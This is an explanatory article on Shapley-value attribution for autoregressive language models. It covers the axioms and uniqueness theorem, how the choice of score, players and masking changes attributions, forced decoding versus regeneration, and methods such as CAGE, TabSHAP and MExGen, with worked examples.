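# Are Shapley attributions well defined for autoregressive language models with masked inputs?

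## The Shapley value and the language model it is applied to

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a jointly produced amount among the members of a group. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 in *A value for n-person games*, and others have since used it to split profits, costs and voting power. Machine-learning researchers later borrowed the rule to explain predictions, treating pieces of a model's input as the group's members and the model's output as the amount to divide. For a language model, the pieces are usually words or fragments of words in a prompt. Each piece gets a number, which users read as its share of the responsibility for what the model wrote.

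Computing the shares requires running the model on many versions of the prompt, each with some pieces missing. Shapley proved that the division is unique once every version has a value. His theorem does not specify how to obtain those values, and the method is far from obvious for generated text because a typical text-generating model has nothing that represents a missing word. Whether the attributions are well defined therefore depends largely on what "well defined" means.

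### How the model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. An autoregressive model takes a sequence of tokens and returns the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To generate text, the software picks one token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

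Write x for the prompt and y for an output of T tokens. The probability of the whole output is then a product of next-token probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here y with the subscript "<t" stands for the output tokens before position t. If an output has two tokens, with probability 0.5 for the first and 0.2 for the second given the first, the whole output has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Most people use the logarithm of this probability, which turns the product into a sum with one term per output token.

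The formula is exact and holds for any y, including one that the model would hardly ever write. An analyst can therefore hold an answer fixed, change the prompt, and compute the answer's new probability. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses this to measure the importance of a prompt token. It compares the probability of a response given the full prompt with its probability when that token could have been anything in the vocabulary.

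Each layer of the model holds one vector of numbers for every position in the sequence. The attention step updates each vector with a weighted average of information from across the sequence, using positive weights that sum to one. Autoregressive models use causal attention, in which a position draws only on itself and earlier positions. Changing the fifth token of a prompt can therefore alter only the vectors at position five and later. In the phrase "not good", the vector at "good" may already include the negation, but the vector at "not" contains no information about "good".

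The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position. An early word can affect the prediction directly, if the last position attends to it, or indirectly, through the vectors of words in between. Because the attention weights sum to one, removing a token redistributes its weight among the remaining tokens.

### Players, coalitions and the formula

A cooperative game has a set of players, and any subset of them is a coalition. A function v assigns every coalition S a number v(S), called its worth. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) follows the usual convention that the empty coalition has worth zero.

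When the Shapley value is applied to a language model, a player is a unit of input that can receive credit, and a coalition is the set of players left in place while the others are absent. The value function v combines a score, which is a single number computed from the model's output (such as the log-probability of an answer), with a definition of absence. The score is rarely zero when every player is absent, so the Shapley value divides v(all players) minus v(no players) among the players.

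Giving each player the average worth of the coalitions that contain that player does not divide the total sensibly. Gevaert and Saeys give a game with three players, worth 1, 2 and 4 on their own. Players 1 and 2 together are worth 3, players 1 and 3 are worth 5, players 2 and 3 are worth 7, and all three are worth 8. The averages are 4.25, 5 and 6, which add up to 15.25 rather than 8. The division is also unfair, because player 1 adds exactly 1 to any coalition, yet its share would rise if player 2 became more productive.

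Shapley's rule looks instead at marginal contributions, v(S with i) minus v(S), the amount by which player i raises the worth of a coalition on joining it. That amount depends on who is already there, so the rule averages it. In his own later account, Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, lines the players up in a random order, with all orders equally likely, and takes the expected contribution of player i to the players ahead of it. With n players, and P for the set of players ahead of i in the order π:

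$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl(v(P_{\pi,i}\cup\{i\})-v(P_{\pi,i})\bigr)$$

The same number can be had by summing over coalitions:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

*The Shapley value*, a set of lecture notes from Paris-Dauphine, shows why the two formulas agree. The members of S can be ordered before i in |S|! ways, and the remaining players can be ordered after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. The product is the number of orders in which the players before i are exactly those in S. The fraction in the second formula is the share of all orders in which that happens. For the three-player game above, either formula gives 1, 2.5 and 4.5, which sum to 8. Player 1 gets 1, the amount it always adds.

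The "order" here is the order in which players join a coalition, not the order of words in the text. When "good" joins before "not", the analyst compares a text that has only "good" with a text that has both words in their original positions. The number of coalitions doubles with every player. Twenty tokens give more than a million coalitions, so software usually evaluates only a sample.

### A worked example

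Take a prompt that contains the words "not good" about a film and ends by asking for a verdict. Only these two words are players; the rest of the prompt always stays. The score is the log-odds of a positive continuation, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model continues with a favourable verdict. Zero means even odds. The numbers are invented, but they behave as one might expect:

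- v(none) = 0, a probability of 50 per cent
- v(good) = 2, about 88 per cent
- v(not) = −0.5, about 38 per cent
- v(both) = −1.5, about 18 per cent

With two players there are only two orders to average over.

| Order of joining | "not" adds | "good" adds |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| "good", then "not" | −3.5 | 2.0 |
| Average | −2.0 | 0.5 |

So "good" gets 0.5 and "not" gets −2. They sum to −1.5, the difference in score between the prompt with both words and the prompt with neither. The 0.5 is the average of +2, the effect of adding "good" when "not" is absent, and −1, the effect when "not" is present. The sentence as written contains "not", so "good" lowers its score by 1, and a user would be wrong to take the positive attribution to mean that "good" made this verdict more favourable.

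### Why the axioms leave only one answer

The case for this average over some other one rests on four axioms:

- Efficiency: the attributions sum to v(all players) minus v(no players).
- Symmetry: two players that have equal effects in every coalition get equal attributions.
- Null player: a player that changes no coalition's value gets zero.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

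*The Shapley value*, a textbook chapter by Maschler, Solan and Zamir, states the uniqueness theorem with these four axioms, except that it requires only additivity, the case of a plain sum. Shapley needed only three axioms in 1953 because his efficiency axiom implies the null-player axiom. As Sobolev's *Shapley value* presents it, the efficiency axiom also requires that if only the members of some group T affect any coalition's worth, then T's members share out exactly v(T). Adding a player with no effect to T must leave that sum unchanged, so the added player gets zero.

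Exactly one rule satisfies all the axioms on every game with a given set of players, and that rule is the average above. The proof starts with a group R and the game that is worth 1 when all of R is present and 0 otherwise, which game theorists call a unanimity game. Players outside R never affect the game's worth, so they get zero. Players inside R are interchangeable, so they get equal amounts. The amounts must sum to 1, so the axioms require each member of R to get 1 divided by the size of R.

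Every other game can be written as a weighted sum of unanimity games in exactly one way. This is because a game with n players is a list of 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, one for each non-empty coalition, and there are also 2ⁿ − 1 unanimity games, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. By linearity, the attributions for the unanimity games therefore determine the attributions for every game.

The "not good" game is the sum of 2 times the unanimity game of "good", −0.5 times that of "not", and −3 times that of the pair. The last coefficient, −1.5 − 2 + 0.5 = −3, is the effect of the two words together beyond what each does alone. The axioms split it equally, −1.5 each, so "good" gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and "not" gets −0.5 − 1.5 = −2. This equal split follows from the axioms and is not a finding about the model. Because v contains no information about which word operates on which, the split cannot reflect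 that "not" reverses "good" and hardly the other way round, which might be a reason to assign all of the −3 to "not".

Without the efficiency axiom, other rules become possible, such as the Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition the same weight. It matches the Shapley value for two players, but in a three-player unanimity game it gives each player a quarter and leaves the last quarter unassigned, while the Shapley value gives each player a third. The Paris-Dauphine notes describe linearity (in its additive form) as the hardest axiom to motivate, because adding two games together may produce behaviour unrelated to either. They also point to H. P. Young's 1985 derivation of the same value without additivity, from symmetry, efficiency and the condition that a player's share depends only on that player's marginal contributions. Doubts about linearity alone are therefore a weak reason to give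 up uniqueness.

The theorem concerns a rule for all games, but someone explaining one answer to one prompt has only one game and may not care what the rule does on others. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) largely removes this difficulty by showing that the axioms already fix the value of a given game when applied only to that game's subgames (roughly, the games that remain when some of the players can no longer contribute) and to sums and differences of those. For "not good", this means the game itself, the game where only "good" counts, the game where only "not" counts, and what one can build from them.

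The Shapley value reached most machine-learning users through SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Gevaert and Saeys list earlier Shapley-based methods for explaining models, from 2001, 2009 and 2010. Lundberg and Lee considered explanations in which a prediction is the sum of a base value and one term per feature. They showed that only one such explanation has three properties, which they called local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy is essentially the Shapley value's efficiency property. They noted that all three were already familiar from classical work on estimating Shapley values. More recent work has applied Shapley values to generated text. For example, *TokenShapley* (2025) gives every token in a context document a Shapley value for its contribution to a chosen token of the model's response.

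### What "well defined" can mean

The Paris-Dauphine notes end their proof with the words "hence the Shapley value is well defined", meaning that for every v, exactly one assignment of numbers to players satisfies the axioms. The formula is finite arithmetic on a finite list of numbers, so it always gives a result. Even if the values of v came from a random-number generator, the attributions would exist, be unique and satisfy every axiom. The proof therefore doesn't show that the attributions have anything to do with a language model.

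A stricter requirement is that the attributions hold up when the analyst's arbitrary choices change. Suppose a different but equally defensible way of making "good" absent gave v(not) = 1 instead of −0.5, with the other three values unchanged. "Good" would then get −0.25 and "not" would get −1.25. The sum is still −1.5 and the axioms still hold, but the sign on "good" has flipped. The share of "good" is 0.25 − v(not)/2, so it is positive only when v(not), the score of a prompt that nobody wrote, is below 0.5.

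Published methods also disagree in this way. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, ran four of them on a toy model that ignored one of its two features. One method gave the ignored feature half of the credit and the other three gave it none, because they filled in absent features differently. Shapley's theorem applies to all four, since each computed the unique Shapley value of its own game.

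A Shapley value may also not answer the specific question someone has about the model. For example, they might want to know how the verdict would have changed if the reviewer had left out the word "not". The table above shows that the score would have been 3.5 higher. The Shapley value of "not" is −2 because it averages this case with another in which "not" appears in a prompt without "good". That average may be useful for some purposes, but anyone who takes −2 as the effect of leaving out "not" will get the size of the effect wrong.

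If everyone represented absent words in the same way, attributions would stop varying from one analyst to the next, but they might still have no clear meaning. Some variation is also harmless. Someone who asks how the model's response to "not good" differs from its response to "quite good" has specified the comparison, and a different comparison should give different numbers. Sensitivity to how absent words are represented is a problem mainly when that choice came from a software default unrelated to what the user wanted to know.

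Shapley's theorem establishes only that the value exists and is unique for a given v. Shapley himself warned in 1967 that v is not always an adequate description of a game. In his economic examples it usually was, to a first approximation. One of them has a landlord with a cornfield and peasants without land. The worth of the landlord plus three peasants is the crop that three labourers can bring in. That group could actually work the field, and someone could measure the crop. The worth of "not" without "good" cannot be measured until somebody decides what text, or what altered computation, counts as "not" without "good".

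### The choices left open

Gevaert and Saeys say that any attribution method based on removing features involves three choices: which behaviour of the model to explain, how to remove features, and how to summarise the results. If one accepts the axioms, Shapley's theorem determines the third choice but not the first two. Text requires a further choice of what counts as a feature, because a prompt has no agreed list of them.

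The attributions depend on which score is being explained. The example used the log-odds of a positive continuation. If we use the plain probability instead, with the same model behaviour, "good" gets about 0.09 and "not" about −0.41, so the ratio of their magnitudes changes from 4 to about 4.4. This is a small change, and switching from one word of the answer to the whole answer can matter far more. *TokenShapley* explains a single response token at a time, while *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* uses the probability of the entire response.

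Shapley values also depend on which units are treated as players. Suppose an effect occurs only when three tokens are all present, and two of them are fragments of one word. If each token is a player, each gets a third of the effect, so the word gets two thirds. If the word is a single player, it gets half, even though the model is the same. The Banzhaf value, as Gevaert and Saeys note, keeps the total of two players the same when they are merged, but it does not satisfy efficiency.

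The last choice is how to represent an absent token. An analyst can delete the token, replace it with another or average over many replacements, and each option defines a different game for the same model and prompt. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-based attribution, and trace much of the disagreement between methods to the ambiguity in defining it.

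## Which output is explained, and which tokens can receive credit

A classifier returns one result for each input, so it is usually clear which output to explain. A language model generates an answer one token at a time, using the tokens it has already generated to predict the next one. The third token of an answer is therefore an output at one step and part of the input at the next. Attributing the answer requires deciding whether the generated tokens can receive credit, and whether they should change when the prompt does.

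*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks for "The dog is black" in French, to which the model replies "Le chien est noir". "Le chien est" helps the model predict "noir" by making a French adjective likely, but the colour comes from "black" in the prompt. Either "Le chien est" or "black" could reasonably get most of the credit, depending on whether the user wants to know what helped with this one prediction or where its content came from.

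### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen argues that attribution scores for a generative model have no fixed meaning until the analyst has specified five things, which together make up an "Attribution Contract":

- Score: the number to attribute, such as the log-probability of a token.
- Conditioning: what stays fixed. The model still reads this text, but the analyst never masks it and it gets no credit.
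- Output: the token or passage to explain.
- Process: how the model generates text. Autoregressive models write from left to right, while some other language models revise a whole passage many times.
- Eligible features: whatever can receive credit. In a Shapley attribution, these are the players.

For autoregressive models, Nguyen describes three common contracts.

| Contract | Score | What stays fixed | Players |
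|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | log-probability of one output token | nothing | prompt and earlier output |
| Prompt-conditioned | log-probability of one output token | earlier output | prompt |
| Span-level | log-probability of a whole passage | the passage | prompt |

Treating the earlier output as fixed text instead of as a player also changes the prompt's credit. Suppose the log-odds of "noir" are 0 when both the prompt word "black" and the earlier output "Le chien est" are absent, 1 when only one is present, and 5 when both are present. If both are players, each gets 2.5. If "Le chien est" is fixed, "black" gets 5 − 1 = 4, because it no longer shares the effect of the combination. Computing the attribution with both players and then ignoring the score of "Le chien est" still gives "black" 2.5 instead of the prompt-conditioned value of 4.

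Nguyen's "self-attribution fallacy" is reading a next-token attribution as if it were about the prompt. Suppose a model's summary of a document contains an invented fact, and an engineer attributes the invented word to all the text before it. Most of the credit goes to the preceding words of the summary and little to the document. The engineer might conclude that the document didn't contribute to the error and start changing how the model generates text. But the preceding words would get a lot of credit in almost any fluent text, because they help predict the next word. To find out which part of the document contributed, the engineer should make only the document's words players and hold the preceding words of the summary fixed.

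The prompt-conditioned contract itself limits that advice. Suppose a passage in the document led the model to write a misleading first sentence, and the invented fact followed from that sentence. Keeping the first sentence fixed then hides the passage's influence, and the engineer could again wrongly conclude that the document did not matter.

### How much the choices change the scores

Nguyen tested the effect of these choices on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, with the first 120 validation questions from Natural Questions Open, a public question-answering dataset. The model's answers were at most 16 tokens long. Nguyen used Integrated Gradients, not the Shapley value, to compute attributions. Integrated Gradients moves the input tokens' vectors in a straight line from zero to their actual values and adds up how strongly the score responds to each token along the way.

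When every token could receive credit, the model's own earlier output received 29% of the attribution, measured by absolute value. The question received 25% and the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before it) 10%. The remaining 36% went to template tokens, which mark things like the start of the user's message. Much of this went to the marker at the beginning of the sequence, which attracts a lot of attention but has no content. The 75% of attribution that fell outside the question is therefore not evidence that the question hardly mattered.

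Nguyen then changed one choice at a time and compared how the two attributions ranked the prompt tokens. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Comparison | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token and prompt-conditioned | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

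A logit is the raw score the model computes for a token before converting all tokens' scores into probabilities. A prompt word that raises every token's logit by the same amount changes neither the probabilities nor the log-probabilities. The low correlation between probability and log-probability is more surprising, since either can be computed from the other.

The figures come from one method, one model and short factual answers, so they may well differ for Shapley values. Some of the disagreement might be numerical error. Integrated Gradients attributions should add up to the total change in score, but on this model their sum was often far off because of how the model routes tokens to different sub-networks. Even so, small examples with exact numbers show how both kinds of change can alter Shapley values too.

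### Keeping the answer or writing a new one

Once the analyst masks part of the prompt, the model may no longer write the original answer. In forced decoding, the analyst keeps the original answer and computes its probability under the masked prompt. In regeneration, the model writes a new answer for each masked prompt, and the analyst scores the new answer.

Suppose a prompt is a request for a formal greeting, and the word "formal" is the only player. The model begins with "Dear" if "formal" is in the prompt and with "Hi" if it isn't. The second word depends only on the first, and "Sir" has probability 0.9 after "Dear" and 0.1 after "Hi". With a single player, the Shapley value is the difference that player makes, measured here in the log-probability of "Sir". If "Dear" stays in place, the probability of "Sir" is 0.9 with or without "formal", so "formal" gets 0. If the model writes the first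 word again for each version of the prompt, "formal" gets ln 0.9 − ln 0.1 = ln 9, or about 2.2.

Both numbers are correct. Once the model has written "Dear", the word "formal" makes no further difference to "Sir", but it is why the model wrote "Dear". Forced decoding counts this influence when the score covers the whole greeting. If "formal" raises the probability of "Dear" from 0.01 to 0.99, it gets a credit of ln 99, or about 4.6, for "Dear" and 0 for "Sir". The total includes the influence but doesn't show that "Sir" depended on "formal".

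One could also average the second word's probability over all possible first words, weighted by their probabilities, instead of choosing one. If "Dear" and "Hi" are the only options, "Sir" has an overall probability of 0.892 with "formal" and 0.108 without, so "formal" gets about 2.1. This is arguably the best definition of the total influence on the second word, but it can't be computed exactly for the last sentence of a long answer because the number of possible beginnings grows too quickly with length.

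The main advantage of forced decoding is that it gives every coalition one definite score, which the method in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* relies on. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a study of models that reason in hidden vectors instead of words, scores a fixed answer for a related reason, so that differences between runs come from the intervention and not from random sampling. That study fixed the correct answer rather than the one the model gave. The correct answer's score is just as easy to compute, but it is a different output to explain.

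A fixed answer also gives the model information that the analyst meant to remove. If "French" is missing from the translation prompt, "Le" becomes an unlikely first word. But once "Le" is in the context, it indicates that the answer is in French, and "chien" may be almost as likely as before. "French" would then get most of its credit for the first word, although the whole answer is in French. Forced decoding also scores only one exact wording. If a masked prompt led the model to answer "The capital is Paris" instead of "Paris", the probability of the original text could fall a lot even though the content is the same.

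Regeneration avoids both problems, but the analyst needs a way to compare texts. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) describes a method that leaves out or replaces words in the prompt, generates a new output each time, and measures how far it has shifted from the original. Tools such as TokenSHAP and llmSHAP use similarity between texts as the score. Regeneration is sometimes the only option, because many commercial models return only text, or probabilities for only a few likely tokens.

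Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared forced decoding with regeneration in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*. Their framework, MExGen, attributes summaries and answers to parts of a source text by dropping those parts. For forced decoding, they used the average log-probability of the original output as the score. For regeneration, they used five measures of similarity between the original and regenerated text. In two experiments with different models and tasks, attributions based on log-probability had rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.58 with those based on similarity. Attributions based on different similarity measures agreed better with each other, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.95. So the choice between forced decoding and regeneration seems to have mattered more than the choice of similarity measure.

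It is hard to say which of these scores gives more accurate attributions, because an attribution usually does best when the test uses the score it was computed from. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log-probability when it is available, since it did well across different test scores. However, in a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57% thought explanations based on one similarity measure were more faithful to the model, while 35% chose log-probability. The survey measured how convincing the explanations looked, which is weak evidence about what the model did.

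### Influence that passes through generated text

The greeting example had one intermediate word. When a model works through a problem step by step, a sentence in the prompt may affect the final answer only through several sentences of reasoning, so keeping those sentences fixed can miss much of the prompt sentence's influence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) introduces CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), a framework meant to recover this influence without regenerating anything.

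CAGE starts with any method that attributes one generated token to all the text before it. It applies the method to every generated token, sets negative scores to zero and rescales the others to sum to 1. This gives a table A, in which each row shows how a token's credit divides among earlier tokens. The influence of a prompt token on a later token is then a sum over all chains of tokens that connect them, with the weights multiplied along each chain:

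$$Y=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=A(I-A)^{-1}$$

Here I is the identity matrix. The first term is direct influence, the second is influence through one intermediate token, and so on. The sum is finite because influence only runs forward through the text. In practice, Walker and Ewetz work with sentences rather than tokens to save computation.

In the greeting, "Dear" gets all the credit for "Sir" and "formal" gets all the credit for "Dear", so CAGE gives "formal" an influence of 1 × 1 = 1 on "Sir". The more common procedure, which Walker and Ewetz call row attribution, adds up the direct scores of the prompt tokens and discards the scores of generated tokens, so it would give "formal" no credit for "Sir".

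However, the 1 is a share of credit, not a change in log-probability. It would still be 1 if "Sir" had a probability of 0.9 after "Dear" and 0.8 after "Hi", even though the effect of regeneration would then be only about 0.12. The attribution method that CAGE builds on also measures the effect on "Sir" of masking "Dear", perhaps with a meaningless token, whereas removing "formal" would replace "Dear" with "Hi". Multiplying the two steps therefore does not generally give the effect of regeneration, even before any rescaling.

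Setting negative scores to zero also loses information. In the earlier "not good" example, the Shapley values for the likely unfavourable verdict are +2 for "not" and −0.5 for "good", so CAGE would give "not" all the credit and "good" none. Walker and Ewetz acknowledge that negative scores can be meaningful, but they remove them because signed values passed along many steps cancel out or become unstable. They report that their results were worse without this restriction. They describe CAGE as a simplified account of how influence spreads, not a direct reading of the model's computation.

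CAGE was tested with five attribution methods, none of them the Shapley value, on four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. One test used maths problems with irrelevant sentences added, and measured the proportion of relevant sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an even share of the credit. CAGE did better than row attribution in 17 of 20 comparisons. With a method that masks one sentence at a time, it raised the score for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.26 to 0.44. With Integrated Gradients, it lowered the same model's score from 0.16 to 0.15. The measure assumes that all the relevant sentences matter about equally, which favours any method that spreads credit widely.

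A second test removed prompt sentences in order of their credit and measured how quickly the original output became less probable. CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons in the main results, by an average of 11% on two of the datasets and 16% on the maths problems. This is better evidence that CAGE finds sentences that row attribution misses. But the test still scores the original output, so it does not show that CAGE predicts what the model would write if it reasoned again from a changed prompt.

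### Log-probability, probability and the order of the tokens

With forced decoding, there is a good technical reason to use log-probability. Write x_S for the prompt with only the players in S present. The log-probability of the answer is a sum with one term per output token, so by linearity its attributions are sums too:

$$\log p(y\mid x_S)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x_S,\,y_{<t})\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \phi_i(y)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\phi_i(y_t)$$

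An analyst can therefore compute the attributions for each output token once and add them up for any phrase or for the whole answer. *TokenShapley* uses linearity to go from single response tokens to a full response. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did the same with PartitionSHAP, an existing tool that explains each output token separately, to get one explanation of a whole output. Their own score divides the log-probability by the number of output tokens, which rescales all the attributions without changing their order.

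Attributions computed from the probabilities of individual output tokens do not generally sum to the attribution for the whole output, because probabilities multiply. For example, suppose a prompt has one player, which raises the probability of the first output token from 0.1 to 0.5 and that of the second, given the first, from 0.1 to 0.2. The player's attributions for the two tokens are 0.4 and 0.1, which sum to 0.5. But the probability of the pair rises from 0.01 to 0.10, so the attribution for the pair is only 0.09. With log probabilities, the token attributions are ln 5 and ln 2, which sum to ln 10, the attribution for the pair. The sum also breaks if the model generates a new output for each masked prompt, because the terms no longer refer to the same tokens.

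Probability and log-probability always agree about which of two prompts makes an answer more likely. One might expect them to agree about which word matters more, but they need not. Take three players and the following probabilities of an answer:

| Players present | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.01 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.50 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.80 |

These four values are enough to compare players 1 and 2, because the other coalitions contain both or neither and cancel out:

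$$\phi_1-\phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl(v(1)-v(2)\bigr)+\tfrac12\bigl(v(1,3)-v(2,3)\bigr)$$

With probability as the score, the difference is ½(0.09) + ½(−0.30) = −0.105, so player 2 gets more. With log-probability it is ½ ln 10 + ½ ln(0.5/0.8), or about +0.92, and with log-odds it is about +0.51, so player 1 gets more in both cases. The model behaves identically under all three scores. The sign changes because the logarithm gives more weight to the tenfold gap between 0.10 and 0.01, while probability gives more weight to the gap between 0.50 and 0.80.

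Such a reversal can't happen when the analyst removes one word at a time from the full prompt. If removing one word lowers the probability more than removing another, it also lowers the log-probability more, so the order stays the same. The order of Shapley values can change because each value averages differences that start from many different levels, and rescaling affects some of these differences more than others.

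The sign of an attribution can also depend on which output is explained. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, studied logit and probit models, which add up weighted features and convert the total into a probability. They compared Shapley values for the total, the probability and the final yes-or-no decision, averaging over the possible values of absent features. As an example, take two independent features, both at their average value, with weights of 1, standard deviations of 2 and 1, and an intercept of 1. Both features get zero for the total, but Kumar and Chandran's formulas give them about 0.14 and 0.05 for the probability in the probit model. Learning that a feature is average doesn't change the expected total, but it reduces uncertainty, which raises the expected probability here because the conversion to probability is curved. Features slightly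 below average therefore get negative attributions for the total but positive ones for the probability. Kumar and Chandran also found cases where the most important feature depended on the output.

Several authors prefer logarithmic scores for practical reasons. Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, used Shapley values to examine how language models choose between two flights, with the log-odds of answering "A" rather than "B" as the score. Log-odds avoid the problem that probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly move even when the underlying preference changes a lot. Comparing two specific answers also removes influences that make both more likely. But plain probability is a sensible score for someone who wants to know how often a harmful answer appears, because they may care much more about a rise from 0.50 to 0.80 than about one from 0.01 to 0.10.

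A score can also discard the direction of an effect. *TABSHAP* (Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi, 2026) presents a method for language models that classify rows of a table. It scores a coalition by how similar the model's class probabilities are to those for the full row, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of distance between two probability distributions. Similarity falls whether a coalition makes "high income" too likely or too unlikely, so a positive attribution means that a field helps to reproduce the full prediction, not that it favours high income. Before computing the distance, TabSHAP adds together the probabilities of different spellings of a label, such as "Yes" and "yes". This seems sensible, because otherwise a prompt word that only affects capitalisation could get credit for the classification.

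### Tokens, words, sentences and fields

The remaining choice is what counts as one player. As in the earlier example of a word in two fragments, splitting one word changes the credit the others get. If an effect needs all of words A and B, A gets 1/2 of the credit when B is one player, 1/3 when B is two tokens and 1/5 when B is four. A's share falls even though A is unchanged and the model may respond in the same way to every prompt that contains all of B or none of it. Because models have different tokenisers, differences between their token attributions can partly reflect how they split words.

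Adding up the values of B's pieces does not undo this, because A's value is still 1/3. *TokenShapley* values a context sentence by adding up the values of its tokens. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) suggests redefining a player as a group of tokens, which is a different calculation. If an effect needs r tokens and a group contains g of them, adding up gives the group g/r, while treating the group as one player gives it 1/(r − g + 1). The two results agree unless the effect needs several tokens inside the group and at least one outside it, but such effects must be common in ordinary text.

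Making words the players removes the dependence on the tokeniser. Mohammadi did this partly to compare different models on the same players, and partly because words are what a researcher writes and can change. Each flight question had 49 players, including line breaks. Each price or travel time counted as one player with its unit. For one question, the two prices and two travel times together received only 11.2% of the credit in Muse Glimmer. The most influential player was the letter "B" in the instruction to answer "A or B".

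How far that reflects the model depends partly on the list of players. If all 49 players had equal shares, four of them would total 8.2%, so a low total for four players is not surprising in itself. Mohammadi checked this with another model, Qwen 3.8 27B. With each word as its own player, the prices and times received a median of 19.1% of the credit over sixteen flight questions. Masking the words in other ways, or using probability or log-probability as the score, gave medians from 16.4% to 24.6%. Grouping words into larger players raised the share, because a price grouped with its neighbours is also credited with their contributions, and because positive and negative contributions cancel within a group. The percentage therefore depends on the grouping, but much of the credit still went to wording after regrouping. Even when all the other words were combined into one player, that player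 received more than a third of the credit.

MExGen uses players of several sizes. It first attributes the output to sentences or paragraphs, then splits the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and repeats the calculation, which keeps the computation manageable for long documents. Users can exclude punctuation, system prompts and template text, which then stay fixed. In Nguyen's experiment, the system prompt and template tokens together received 46% of the attribution, so excluding them could change the results considerably.

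Larger players suit some text better than single words do. In the film-review example, "not good" as a single player gets −1.5, the full change in score, and there is no separate positive score for "good" to misread. However, the user no longer learns how much each word contributed. Cancellation can also mislead the step-by-step procedure. A sentence in which one phrase adds 3 and another subtracts 3 may score close to zero, so MExGen would probably never split it. Splitting one sentence can change the exact Shapley values of the sentences that remain whole, for the same reason that A fell from 1/2 to 1/3. A sentence's scores before and after its neighbour is split therefore come from different games and should not be compared directly.

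Tables are perhaps the clearest case for grouping tokens, because they are already divided into fields. TabSHAP writes a row as a series of fields such as "age:50" and removes a field as a whole. Masking only the "5" would leave "age:0", which describes a newborn, so the change in the model's output would be poor evidence of how much age matters. Removing whole fields avoids this problem and gives attributions for the items that a bank or a hospital records. In tests on income and heart-disease data, removing fields in TabSHAP's order lowered the model's confidence faster than removing them at random.

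TabSHAP's choice of players is sensible, but its attributions are not Shapley values. Chaudhary and colleagues call their estimator a proxy. It takes the average score of sampled coalitions that contain a field and subtracts the average score of those that don't. If all coalitions were included with equal weight, this difference would be the Banzhaf value. TabSHAP then subtracts the lowest attribution from every attribution and rescales them to sum to 1. If three fields have attributions of −0.1, 0 and 0.3, the reported values are 0, 0.2 and 0.8. The field with no measured effect now gets a fifth of the credit, and the field with a negative effect appears irrelevant.

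## Random outputs and sampled coalitions

When the model writes a new answer for each masked prompt, v(S) usually has no single value. Most chat systems sample each token from the model's predicted distribution, so the same list of symptoms can produce "influenza" on one run and "a common cold" on the next, with different scores. Shapley's formula requires one number per coalition, so the analyst has to decide which number to use.

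Forced decoding avoids the problem, and SHAP's *Custom text generation and debugging biased outputs* uses it to score a fixed sentence. Another option is greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) uses it to explain answers to questions about long documents. But most changes in probability don't change the greedy output. If the model chooses between two one-word diagnoses, a symptom that raises the probability of "influenza" from 0.51 to 0.99 gets no credit because the answer stays the same, while one that raises it from 0.49 to 0.51 gets all the credit because the answer changes.

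### Expected scores and sampled scores

The score of coalition S is a random variable, V(S). One way to get an ordinary game is to use the expected score, v̄(S) = E[V(S)], the average over infinitely many runs. Another is to run the model once per coalition and use the resulting table of scores. Both games are deterministic, so each has a unique Shapley value that satisfies all the axioms. However, rerunning the model to fill in a new table will give different attributions, while the expected game stays the same.

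*Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) writes such a game as V(S, U), where U is an outside source of randomness and any fixed U gives an ordinary game. Because the Shapley value is linear in the scores, the attributions from many tables average out to those of the expected game:

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi_i(V)]=\phi_i(\bar v)$$

The average doesn't show how much the individual tables vary. *Explaining the Uncertain* (2023) therefore keeps the randomness in the attributions. It restates symmetry, efficiency and linearity for random scores and shows that only one allocation satisfies them. Each player's share in that allocation is a random variable, so an analyst can report both its mean and its spread.

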